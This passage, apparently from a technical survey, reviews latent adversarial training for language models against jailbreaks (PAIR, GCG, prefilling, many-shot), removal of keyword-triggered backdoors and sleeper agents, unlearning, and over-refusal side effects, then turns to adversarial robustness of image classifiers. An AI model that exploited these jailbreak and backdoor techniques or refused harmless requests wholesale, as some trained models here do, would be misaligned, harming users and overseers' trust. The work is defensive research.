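Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request with a refusal, a harmful answer or gibberish. One perturbation gives these responses probabilities of $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$, and another gives $(0.3, 0.65, 0.05)$. The untargeted attacker maximizes the loss on the refusal, so it picks the first perturbation (2.30 versus 1.20), even though the model would mostly produce gibberish. The targeted attacker minimizes the loss on the harmful answer, so it picks the second (0.43 versus 2.30). Targeting therefore concentrates training on the failure that the developer wants to prevent.

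### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, added targeted attacks on the residual stream to several existing training methods, including training against jailbreaks. The residual stream is the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to.

1. Take a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a refusal $y$.
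2. Use PGD to find perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate L2 limit for each layer.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the loss on both answers.
4. Add a loss on harmless conversations, with no attack, and update the weights.

With $p_\delta$ for the perturbed model's probabilities, the attacker minimises

$$-\log p_\delta(\hat y \mid x) - \log\big(1 - p_\delta(y \mid x)\big)$$

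and the model minimises the same expression with the two answers swapped. The second term is gentler than the away loss in continuous adversarial training, which falls without limit. Here, the penalty on a harmful answer with a probability of 0.01 is only 0.01, so the model gains almost nothing by pushing it lower.

The attacker perturbs only the prompt's positions, because the attacker and the model train on different answers. For Llama-2, the term for harmless conversations is the ordinary loss on their answers. For Llama-3, it is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which Sheshadri and colleagues found generally worked better.

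### Jailbreak results

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. PAIR is the rewording attack from the previous section, and GCG is the suffix attack. Prefilling attacks supply the start of the model's answer, and many-shot attacks use very long prompts.

| Training | MMLU | PAIR success | Prefilling success | GCG success | Many-shot success |
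|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 63.8% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks | 61.3% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Training with the attacks improves on plain refusal training but lowers the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from perturbing the deeper layers, because the last row also includes embedding attacks.

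The Llama-2 experiments separate the effect of latent attacks from that of embedding attacks. Training against embedding attacks alone reduced the success rate of PAIR to 3.0%, prefilling to 4.3% and GCG to 1.9%. Adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness, but could improve the result on any of the six tests by at most 4.3 points. The model's compliance with harmless requests rose from 94.4% to 96.2%, while its score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, fell from 0.62 to 0.59.

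Latent training has a much clearer advantage in computation over R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), which trains on a constantly refreshed pool of GCG attacks made of real tokens. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, while training with embedding attacks took nine times as many, whether or not latent attacks were added. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as latent training. The model trained with latent attacks matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

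The absolute success rates depend heavily on the grader. Switching from one automatic grader to another raised PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 from 8.9% to 54.0%, although the comparison between training methods was similar under both.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that targeting the latent attacks helped. Training with untargeted attacks gave comparable or slightly worse protection in most tests and much worse protection against prefilling and GCG, although it harmed general performance less.

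Training against deeper attacks also worked better in a separate experiment on classifiers. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to classify film reviews. GCG changed Llama-3.1-8B's classification in 2% of cases after latent training and 8% after embedding training. The rates were 10% and 35% for Qwen-2.5-3B, and 14% and 19% for Pythia-1.4B. But latent training updated all the weights, while embedding training updated less than 1% of them, so the depth of the attack may not explain the whole difference.

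### Removing backdoors

Targeted attacks might also help when a developer knows roughly what a hidden behaviour is but not what triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models that another group had trained to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a secret keyword. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Like CAPO, it is a form of preference training, but it minimises

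$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta h}}$$

where $h$ is the quantity defined for CAPO in the previous section. The attacker perturbs layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful answer.

A reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. After plain DPO, answers to prompts with the keyword still scored between $-12.7$ and $-1.3$. With latent attacks, three of the models scored between 2.5 and 2.8 on these prompts, but another scored only 0.0. That model scored 3.9 without the keyword, so the keyword still had a strong effect on it.

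Knowing something about the trigger helped a little. In a second experiment, the training prompts included keywords that a red team had guessed, and scores with latent attacks ranged from 0.7 to 3.8. Plain DPO still scored $-12.7$ on one model. Latent attacks usually lowered MMLU by less than a percentage point, although one model trained with guessed keywords lost 2.3 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the "sleeper agent" problem, named after a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated the year 2024. Ordinary adversarial training had strengthened that backdoor. The results are encouraging, but the claim is too strong because the attacker's target closely matched the hidden behaviour and every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters. A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't guess what it does would have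 to use untargeted attacks, which sometimes strengthened the trojans in Casper and colleagues' experiments.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to make a model forget a subject. Sheshadri and colleagues tested them on hazardous biology, using a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B scored 62.5% before unlearning. Gradient ascent, which makes texts on the subject less likely, lowered this to 37.4%. Adding perturbations that help the model recall those texts lowered it to 26.9%.

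Training with latent attacks made the knowledge harder to recover but did not erase it. Brief retraining on two examples brought the score back to 63.0% for the model trained without latent attacks and 55.4% for the model trained with them. Across all the biology and cybersecurity experiments, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for models trained without latent attacks and 59.9% for those trained with them. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the method removes the circuits behind unwanted behaviour.

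In a milder test, they trained Llama-2 to forget the Harry Potter books. When prompts included summaries of the books, the model's familiarity score was 0.116 after ordinary unlearning and 0.039 after unlearning with latent attacks. Its MMLU score fell by 1.7 points.

### Removing the refusal direction

A targeted attack needs a written harmful answer and a new search for each request. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) avoids both. Its method, ReFAT, builds on the finding that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. The direction comes from a difference of means:

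$$\delta = \text{mean of } h(x) \text{ over harmless requests} \;-\; \text{mean of } h(x) \text{ over harmful requests}$$

Suppose a layer has two features, with averages of $(1, 1)$ on harmless requests and $(1, 5)$ on harmful ones. The harmless average minus the harmful one is $(0, -4)$. Adding this difference to a harmful request's activations removes the signal that the request is harmful but leaves the first feature unchanged. ReFAT removes this signal during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it.

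The direction changes as the model learns, so ReFAT recomputes it every four training steps from 32 sampled instructions. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed this step at 0.24 seconds, compared with 0.85 seconds for a targeted search. But a single direction can only switch refusal off, and Chen and colleagues argue that the model then tends to comply directly. Real jailbreaks also produce harmful answers as role-play, code or text in other languages.

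### Sampling from a wider distribution of prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail when an attacker rewords or translates a request. They attribute these failures to training sets that cover too little of the range of possible prompts.

Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates more prompts with a diffusion language model. This model learns the joint distribution of prompts and answers, so it can take an answer and generate varied prompts that might have led to it. MixAT instead rewrites requests using a fixed list of persuasion strategies. DAT then runs continuous adversarial training on the generated prompts. These prompts are more varied, but the attack still targets fixed harmful answers. Hu and colleagues report substantially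 higher robustness than earlier methods.

### Rewarding diverse attacks

Chen and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, uses no target answer. It optimizes many perturbations at once to change the model's later activations in different ways.

1. Choose $K$ random directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ of length 1. The experiments use 64.
2. Add each direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations at layer 10.
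3. At layer 20, measure how far the activations move, and average this shift over a batch of eight harmful requests. Call the result $c_k$.
4. Adjust the directions for ten steps to increase the nuclear norm of the matrix $C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$.
5. Train the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to keep its original predictions on harmless ones.

For two shifts of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$, the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) equals

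$$\sqrt{1 + \cos\varphi} + \sqrt{1 - \cos\varphi}$$

If both shifts are $(1, 0)$, the angle between them is zero and the norm is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. If they are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the norm is 2. For two shifts of length 1 at 60 degrees, the norm is 1.93. The total squared length is 2 in every case, so an objective based only on length would not distinguish these cases. Longer shifts also raise the norm, but two identical shifts would each need a length of 1.41 to match two perpendicular shifts of length 1.

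Averaging the shift over requests also rewards directions that move different requests' activations the same way. If a direction moves one request's activations by $(1, 0)$ and another's by $(0, 1)$, the average shift has length 0.71. If it moves both by $(1, 0)$, the length is 1.

Nothing in this objective refers to harm, so it could in principle produce 64 kinds of gibberish. In one recorded search, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random directions to 72% after two steps, then stayed between 62% and 72%. The directions' effects became less varied by the paper's own measure, the effective number of independent shifts, which fell from 55 to about 42. The harmful answers did become more varied in meaning. Random directions already have varied effects, so the search mainly finds harmful directions while keeping them from all becoming alike.

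### How the latent methods compare

Chen and colleagues trained three models with each method. The attack score, from 0 to 100, is an average over seven attacks, and a higher score means more harmful answers. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but risky-looking requests that the model refuses.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: attack score | Qwen2.5-7B: over-refusal | Llama-3-8B: attack score | Llama-3-8B: over-refusal | Mistral-7B: attack score | Mistral-7B: over-refusal |
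|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 5.6% | 15.7 | 10.0% | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| Targeted | 10.2 | 21.5% | 6.6 | 38.4% | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 16.7% | 7.2 | 29.9% | 12.1 | 3.6% |
| DAT | 8.7 | 15.4% | 6.3 | 27.4% | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 19.5% | 5.3 | 4.2% |

Target-free training has the lowest attack score on all three models. Its clearest advantage is against an attack that disguises requests as code. The earlier methods barely reduced that attack's score, from 22–26 to 19–23, while target-free training reduced it to 6–9. On Llama-3, target-free training gets nearly three-quarters of its lead over DAT from this attack. All the methods substantially reduced the scores of multilingual attacks.

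The over-refusal results call for some caution because Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 risky-looking requests from the same benchmark they tested on, though not on the test requests themselves. A model trained this way might refuse more often on a different benchmark.

An ablation on Qwen compared one targeted direction with 64 dissimilar directions and with a full set of 512. The 64 directions protected the model as well as the 512 did, and both sets protected it better than the single direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than the number of directions. The result shows that 512 directions are unnecessary, but testing the effect of diversity would also require comparing the 64 dissimilar directions with 64 similar ones.

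They also report that constructing each attack takes 0.31 passes, compared with 20 for a targeted search. They get that figure by dividing 20 passes by 64 directions, but each pass processes all 64 directions together and needs about 64 times the activation memory. The measured time per direction did fall, from 0.85 to 0.012 seconds.

### Training fewer weights

An eight-step PGD attack takes about two-thirds of the computation in latent training, according to He and colleagues. Their method, LAT-ReFT, reduces the work on both the attack and the weight update. It freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the activations $h$ at one layer:

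$$h \;\to\; h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ pick out a few directions in the activations. The correction replaces the activations' coordinates along those directions, $Rh$, with learned values $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest unchanged. To save computation on the attack, LAT-ReFT searches for perturbations on a copy of the model that omits the quarter of feed-forward neurons that matter least to the loss.

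Across the three film-review classifiers, LAT-ReFT reduced computation per step by an average of 29.6% and peak memory by 57% to 74%, and it trained only 0.0118% of the weights. However, the GCG attack's success rate rose from 2% to 15% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 10% to 26% on Qwen and from 14% to 33% on Pythia. Because these tests used classifiers, they don't show how well LAT-ReFT would protect a chat model.

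The correction has to cover more than the last token, because attention carries the effect of an attack from earlier positions. On Pythia, GCG succeeded in 61% of cases when the correction covered one token and in 26% when it covered twenty. Removing half the neurons instead of a quarter saved more computation, but the perturbations no longer transferred well to the full model, and GCG's success rate rose to 89%.

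In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use random noise instead of searching for a perturbation. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds the noise at layers where noise had previously made a model unsafe, and trains the model to give its original safe answer. After 20 training steps, they average the new weights with the old ones to limit the loss of general ability.

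The training reduced the success rate of random perturbations at the most vulnerable layer from 60% to 28% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These tests used the same kind of noise as the training, so they are weak evidence of robustness to an adversary who searches for the worst perturbation.

### Training without harmful examples

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of training data. It uses 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", while the targeted method it is compared against uses 150,000 harmless and 4,500 harmful examples. The model learns to agree with the 45 statements that describe good traits and disagree with the 21 that describe bad ones, while a latent attack pushes it toward the opposite answer.

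On Llama-3, this took 5 to 10 minutes and lowered PAIR's success rate from 25% to 3%, close to the 2% achieved by targeted latent training. Training on the reversed answers made the model less robust than the original against most attacks, so the content of the statements matters. The method did little for Llama-2, where it lowered GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%, while targeted latent training lowered it to 0%.

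Training on latent attacks can also make ordinary answers more consistent. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) tried to make a model answer equally well however a user phrases a question. They searched for the largest perturbation that barely changes the loss, as a stand-in for a reworded question with the same meaning. Training on these perturbations raised the win rate on each question's worst wording by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

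### Side effects in other groups' tests

Sheshadri and colleagues' tests missed some of the damage to general ability. Le and colleagues also measured a drop of less than two points on MMLU for the latent-trained Llama-3, but its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 45.8%, compared with 67.7% after embedding training. The loss probably depends on the training recipe. When Chen and colleagues ran targeted training with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, the average over three tests that included the same mathematics questions fell by only two points.

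The two groups' results for Llama-2 are hard to reconcile. Sheshadri and colleagues reported an MT-Bench score of 0.59 for one-turn conversations, while Le and colleagues measured 0.24 for the first turn. They also found that the model's score on harmless requests fell from 0.78 to 0.13. A different system prompt or model version might explain the gap, but neither paper identifies the cause.

The measured rate of over-refusal depends just as much on the test. The latent-trained Llama-3 complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests that Sheshadri and colleagues wrote in the style of their harmful ones. Le and colleagues found that latent training led to refusals of 99.6% of requests on a benchmark of harmless requests chosen to look dangerous. Their own method did little better, with 97.3% refused.

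All these groups were comparing latent training with their own defences, so they had less reason to tune it well. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, also tested a defence of their own but still found latent training hard to beat. Their defence adjusts selected features in the model's activations while it is answering, without changing the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, their defence was about as safe as latent training and kept more of the model's general ability. On the other three models, latent training reached higher peak safety, although it used about twice as much training data and, unlike their defence, could not be adjusted after training to balance safety and usefulness.

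## How much of the reported gain over PGD training survives a fair comparison?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues originally reported that TRADES beat PGD training by 9.6 points. On wide residual networks with the same data and training settings, that lead shrinks to two points or less, and TRADES loses one to three points of clean accuracy. MART's lead is close to zero. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) does better, with gains of one to three points. Changing the training images has a much larger effect. With TRADES and one network architecture, adding generated images and training for longer raised robust accuracy by more than 13 points.

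### Weight decay can decide which method wins

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 published CIFAR-10 methods and found little agreement. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005.

They then fixed a recipe for PGD training, changed one setting at a time, and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. On a WRN-34-10, increasing the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, so a researcher who tuned weight decay for clean accuracy would have missed the effect.

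Repeating the experiment with TRADES gave these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Weight decay | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

When TRADES and PGD training use the same weight decay, TRADES leads by 2.2 points at one of the two values and 1.6 at the other. Its lead grows to 5.1 points if only TRADES uses the larger value, but PGD training leads by 1.3 if only PGD training uses it.

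Early stopping erased TRADES's lead over PGD training in Rice and colleagues' comparison, but the two methods may not have been trained with the same weight decay. Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD training, while the original TRADES code uses 0.0002.

Other routine training choices affect measured robustness. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 without changing the learning rate lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%, and scaling the learning rate to match brought it back to 55.5%. On a ResNet-18, replacing the usual optimiser with Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 points. Label smoothing and a smooth activation function each added about half a point on the WRN-34-10, but together they added only 0.8.

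Pang and colleagues also tested friendly adversarial training, which stops the attack soon after it succeeds. On a ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. It lowered accuracy by less than one point under ten-step PGD, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack.

### PGD training, TRADES and MART on equal terms

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 robust networks to compare losses, data, network sizes and other choices. Most of the experiments used a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with ten attack steps and early stopping on separate validation images. They tested the networks with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. On published models, this combination gave almost the same results as the full AutoAttack.

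Across ten training runs, the PGD baseline's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. The table shows how each change affected robust accuracy, in percentage points. The additional images are the 500,000 pseudo-labelled ones that Carmon and colleagues collected.

| Change to PGD training | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 more images |
|---|---|---|
| None (robust accuracy) | 50.80% | 58.41% |
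| TRADES loss and attack | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| MART | +1.13 | −0.16 |
| Training budget of 9.6/255 | +1.01 | +0.36 |
| Averaging the weights over training | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activation function | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Attack on the logit gap | −2.01 | −3.23 |

TRADES's gain is about four times the standard deviation, so it is probably real. But clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points without the additional images and 2.6 points with them. Without them, PGD training with a 20% larger budget achieved almost the same robustness and lost only 1.3 points of clean accuracy. Much of TRADES's benefit there is a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, which a larger training budget can also provide. With the additional images, TRADES still led PGD training with the larger budget by 0.7 points.

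MART's gain without additional images came with a 4.3-point drop in clean accuracy. MART also tended to cause gradient masking. In the most extreme case, a WRN-70-16 trained with MART on the larger dataset had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

Robey and colleagues argue that a training attack should maximise the gap between a wrong logit and the correct one. Gowal and colleagues trained networks this way (last row of the table). These networks were slightly more accurate than the baseline under a forty-step attack on the same gap (54.72% against 53.87%) but less accurate under the full test, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to gradient masking. BETA may avoid this problem because it searches separately for each wrong class.

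The attack and the training loss don't have to match. Without additional images, the best combination was the TRADES loss with an attack on cross-entropy, which reached 52.76%. With additional images, the usual TRADES attack on KL divergence was better by half a percentage point.

### The main methods on one architecture

No single study here covers all of PGD training, TRADES, MART, AWP and a one-step method, so the table combines three studies. All three used a WRN-34-10, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and no images beyond CIFAR-10. The last column compares each method with PGD training in the same study.

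| Training method | Passes per weight update | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Difference from PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pang and colleagues* | | | | |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 86.07% | 52.19% | |
| TRADES | 12 | 84.04% | 53.83% | +1.64 |
| FGSM with a random start | 2 | 82.93% | 44.06% | −8.13 |
| Free training | 1 | 88.17% | 45.66% | −6.53 |
| **Activation Amplification and Attenuation** | | | | |
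| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 87.57% | 48.18% | |
| TRADES | 12 | 86.39% | 49.33% | +1.15 |
| MART | 12 | 86.79% | 48.51% | +0.33 |
| *Wu and colleagues* | | | | |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 86.07% | 52.60% | |
| PGD with AWP | 12 | 85.57% | 54.04% | +1.44 |
| TRADES with AWP | 14 | 85.36% | 56.17% | +3.57 |

AWP adds two passes to TRADES and one to PGD training, because with TRADES it must compute the weight gradient again on both the clean and the attacked images.

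The PGD baselines differ by 4.4 points, more than any gain in the last column. The lowest baseline comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, in which Gonçalves and colleagues retrained the standard methods to test a module that rescales a network's activations. They used the same weight decay as Pang and colleagues but trained for 25 epochs after the learning rate first dropped, rather than ten. Robust overfitting may therefore explain much of the difference.

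A weak baseline makes a new method look better. Gonçalves and colleagues' module raised PGD training from 48.18% to 51.62%, a gain of 3.4 points. But that is still below the 52.19% that Pang and colleagues had reached five years earlier with plain PGD training on the same architecture. The module might improve that stronger baseline too, but the experiment doesn't test this. The gain also depends on the attack used to measure it. On a ResNet-18, the module's gain was 9.5 points under PGD-20 and 3.0 under AutoAttack.

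MART is slightly ahead of PGD training here, but in experiments by Yang and colleagues it was 2.1 points behind, and TRADES was only 0.3 points ahead.

AWP has the largest gains in the table, but those figures come from the paper that introduced it. In separate experiments by Stutz and colleagues on a smaller network, AWP outperformed PGD training with early stopping by 1.0 point.

The gap between PGD and FGSM with a random start mixes the effects of training method and training length, since Pang and colleagues trained the FGSM network for 15 epochs and the PGD network for 110. With equal training time in Pan and Yao's benchmark, the newer N-FGSM was 2.7 points behind PGD. Evaluating with multi-step PGD can also overstate the robustness of one-step methods. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WRN-28-10 trained with a one-step method had 51.31% accuracy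 under fifty-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

### Better images with the same loss

In 2023, Wang and colleagues kept the TRADES loss but trained on images generated by a diffusion model. Earlier researchers had done the same with an older diffusion model. The newer model's images are statistically closer to real photographs, although people can't tell the two models' images apart.

The table compares WRN-70-16 networks trained with TRADES:

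| Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million, older model | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million, older model | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 1 million, newer model | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 5 million, newer model | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 50 million, newer model | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The two runs of 2,000 epochs give the clearest comparison of image sources. The newer model's images raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points and clean accuracy by 4.5, even though that run used half as many. Better labels may account for part of this, because the newer model generates each image for a chosen class, whereas a classifier labeled the earlier model's images after they were generated.

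Network size mattered less. With one million images from the newer model and the same training schedule, moving from a WRN-28-10 to the much larger WRN-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 65.54%. Changing the loss mattered least. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about half a point when Cui and colleagues replaced the KL term in a version of this recipe with their improved one.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

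Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on network size, the number of training images and their quality. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images, and used TRADES with $\beta = 5$ throughout. One of their scaling laws is

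$$L = \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b} + E$$

where $L$ is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality, which they measure by comparing the statistics of generated and real images.

With good images, the best network size grows roughly as the 0.48 power of the computation, and the best number of images as the 0.52 power. With a hundred times more computation, the network should therefore be about nine times as large and train on about eleven times as many images. With the worst images, additional images help less, so in another version of the analysis much more of the computation goes into the network.

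By this measure, the best network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network less than a third of the size on more images, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more computation, they trained a WRN-94-16 on 500 million samples and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

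The same laws predict that more computation won't solve the problem. Even with perfect generated images, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and approaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 25,000 current processors about 3,000 years. The estimate is very uncertain because they extrapolate the fitted curve to roughly a billion times the computation of their largest run. It also assumes the same loss and family of networks, and a better method could follow a different curve.

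### When the attack changes what people see

The predicted ceiling may be partly due to the test itself, if some attacks within the 8/255 budget change what an image shows. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong.

On average, the three people got about 64% right. Assuming they would also have recognised the 7,371 images the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. They did about 25 points better on the clean versions, so the attack caused much but not all of the error. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered.

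Using these answers and those of GPT-4, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 images had become ambiguous or appeared to show a different class. Leaving these images out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The study is small, and all three people belonged to the research team. The selection also favours the network, because it removes only images that the network got wrong. Still, the results suggest that a perfect score at this budget is not a sensible target. They also suggest that a gain of a point or two near the ceiling could partly come from fitting labels that no longer match the images.

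### The current leaders

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.71% robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-100 model, from Wang and colleagues, has 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy. Both use TRADES with $\beta = 5$.

This doesn't prove that TRADES is the best loss at this scale. Bartoldson and colleagues took their recipe from Wang and colleagues, who had taken most of theirs from earlier work, and neither group reports a matching run with plain PGD training. The closest evidence is from Gowal and colleagues, who compared the two losses using 500,000 additional images. TRADES had one point higher robust accuracy than plain PGD training and 2.6 points lower clean accuracy.

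The higher record of 75.28% that Bunzel gave in July 2026 belongs to MeanSparse, which has 93.60% clean accuracy. MeanSparse is the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its features. This operation interferes with the gradients that AutoAttack relies on. When the attack replaces the operation with a smooth approximation to compute gradients, accuracy falls to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack lowers the corresponding model's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%. In both cases, the modified network then scores slightly below the original.

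In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues reported a still higher figure, 76.63% on CIFAR-10, without any adversarial training. Their network uses coupled oscillating units that start in random states. Because the model is randomised, this result isn't comparable with those on the leaderboard.

Robust models also remain less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Bunzel found an average gap of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, but more than half of the robust models were compared with a related architecture because no figure was available for the same one. With only exact matches, the gap was 7.9 points. On CIFAR-100, the average gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 for the ten models with exact matches.

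The average includes many older models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, only about two points below an ordinary wide residual network, which reaches about 95% to 96%. This gap slightly understates the accuracy lost to robust training, because most of the ten models trained on millions of additional images and the ordinary networks didn't.

### Do the results carry over to ImageNet?

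None of these controlled comparisons of losses used ImageNet. The nearest evidence comes from Tiny ImageNet. Gonçalves and colleagues trained the three standard methods on it as well as on both CIFAR datasets, with these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Network | Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD training | 44.28% | 21.26% | 16.42% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 46.98% | 23.05% | 14.80% |
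| ResNet-18 | MART | 45.88% | 22.19% | 16.92% |
| WRN-34-10 | PGD training | 48.18% | 23.70% | 18.79% |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 49.33% | 25.51% | 18.20% |
| WRN-34-10 | MART | 48.51% | 23.96% | 19.31% |

TRADES is the most robust method on both CIFAR datasets and the least robust on Tiny ImageNet. PGD-20, a weaker test, would not have shown this drop, because under it TRADES still scored slightly above PGD training on Tiny ImageNet. A different coefficient might restore its lead. Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 5$ on CIFAR but raised it to 8 on Tiny ImageNet.

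The benefit of generated images carries over more clearly to Tiny ImageNet, but its size depends on the generator's training data. A WRN-28-10 trained without generated images reached 21.56% accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy rose to 23.40% with one million images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet, and to 31.30% with one million from a generator trained on the full ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator had learned from many more real photographs. Getting the same advantage for a classifier trained on ImageNet itself would require a generator trained on an even larger collection.

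Robust models also have lower clean accuracy on ImageNet. Bunzel compared 30 robust models with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found an average gap of 8.5 points. The robust models averaged 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The ordinary networks were trained with older recipes, so the gap to a well-trained modern network would probably be larger. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling laws only to wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, and they leave ImageNet and transformers to future work.
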